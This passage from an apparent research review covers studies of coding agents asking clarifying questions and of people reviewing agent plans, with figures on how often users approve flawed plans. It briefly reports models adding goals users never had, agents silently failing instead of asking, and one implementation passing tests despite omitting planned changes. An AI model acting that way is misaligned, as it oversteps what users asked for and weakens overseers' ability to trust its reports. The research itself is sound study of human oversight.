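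These models used the answers badly, even though in theory an answer that carries no penalty can't hurt. After asking, they more often added goals that the person didn't have. Qwen did so in 36% of its answers, compared with 11% without asking. The model playing the person sometimes gave false information, and at other times made the task too easy by listing the goals. A real person might be clearer about their wishes but less able to list them.

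No model asked a question unless told to, but the first experiment called for an immediate list of goals, which did little to encourage questions. The models were also fairly small, with downloadable weights, and the strongest current models could do much better.

### Agents that ask for clarification

Real requests to coding agents often leave things out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measured how often agents asked the user when instructions for managing software systems were incomplete. Over four levels of increasingly unclear intent, Claude Code with a Haiku model asked in 30%, 34% and 63% of runs, then in only 50% at the vaguest level. When agents stopped without acting, they had either asked a question or silently failed, and almost never refused. The surrounding software also affected how often agents asked. One model asked about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode,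 possibly because Codex gives it an explicit tool for asking the user.

An agent also has to recognise when a question is unnecessary. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to judge this. Its agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods that asked at a similar rate could be much worse at deciding when to ask.

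Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve an agent's work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, partly because irrelevant answers cluttered the agent's information. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

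The users in that study were simulated, so the results can't show how annoying the questions were. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests nine recent models on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements, also has a language model play the client. In the user studies in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), participants strongly preferred a coding assistant that asks about vague requests before answering. This suggests that people welcome some questions, but it doesn't show how many they would tolerate in a day's work.

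### Whether people catch bad plans

An agent can show its plan and wait for approval instead of asking questions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote plans for six everyday tasks, and three of the plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Some groups could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan. The table covers the two groups that could not correct its actions.

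| Task | Original plan | Trusted it, among people who couldn't edit | Success without editing | Success when people could edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% |

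People trusted good and flawed plans at about the same rate. The study counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which is too harsh for the credit card task, since the agent usually completed it despite the flaw. The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the unedited plan never worked. Most people trusted it even though a tutorial had explained this limit.

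Across all the groups, being able to edit the plan significantly improved results for the currency task and worsened them for the alarm task. People who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Correcting the agent's actions was more useful for the trip task, where the plan was good but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, correcting actions raised success on this task from 6% to 23%.

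Professionals skim plans too. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who use coding agents. Six described skimming plans or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could undo the changes. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues also cite an earlier system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans, though an approval rate alone can't show how carefully the engineers read them.

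They then built a review tool that highlights the agent's assumptions and decisions and lets people comment on each part. Sixteen developers used it for one task and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. The developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision with the tool, compared with 8.2 in plan mode. They made 15 requests about what the software should do, compared with 7, and 20 about tests or evidence, compared with 6. Of the requests that the researchers could check, agents carrying out the accepted plans followed 31 of the 33 made with the tool and 11 of the 18 made without it.

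The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the tool helps people catch bad plans. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. One of the 32 passed even though it left out the planned web and mobile changes. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a plan they had reviewed with the tool (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code.
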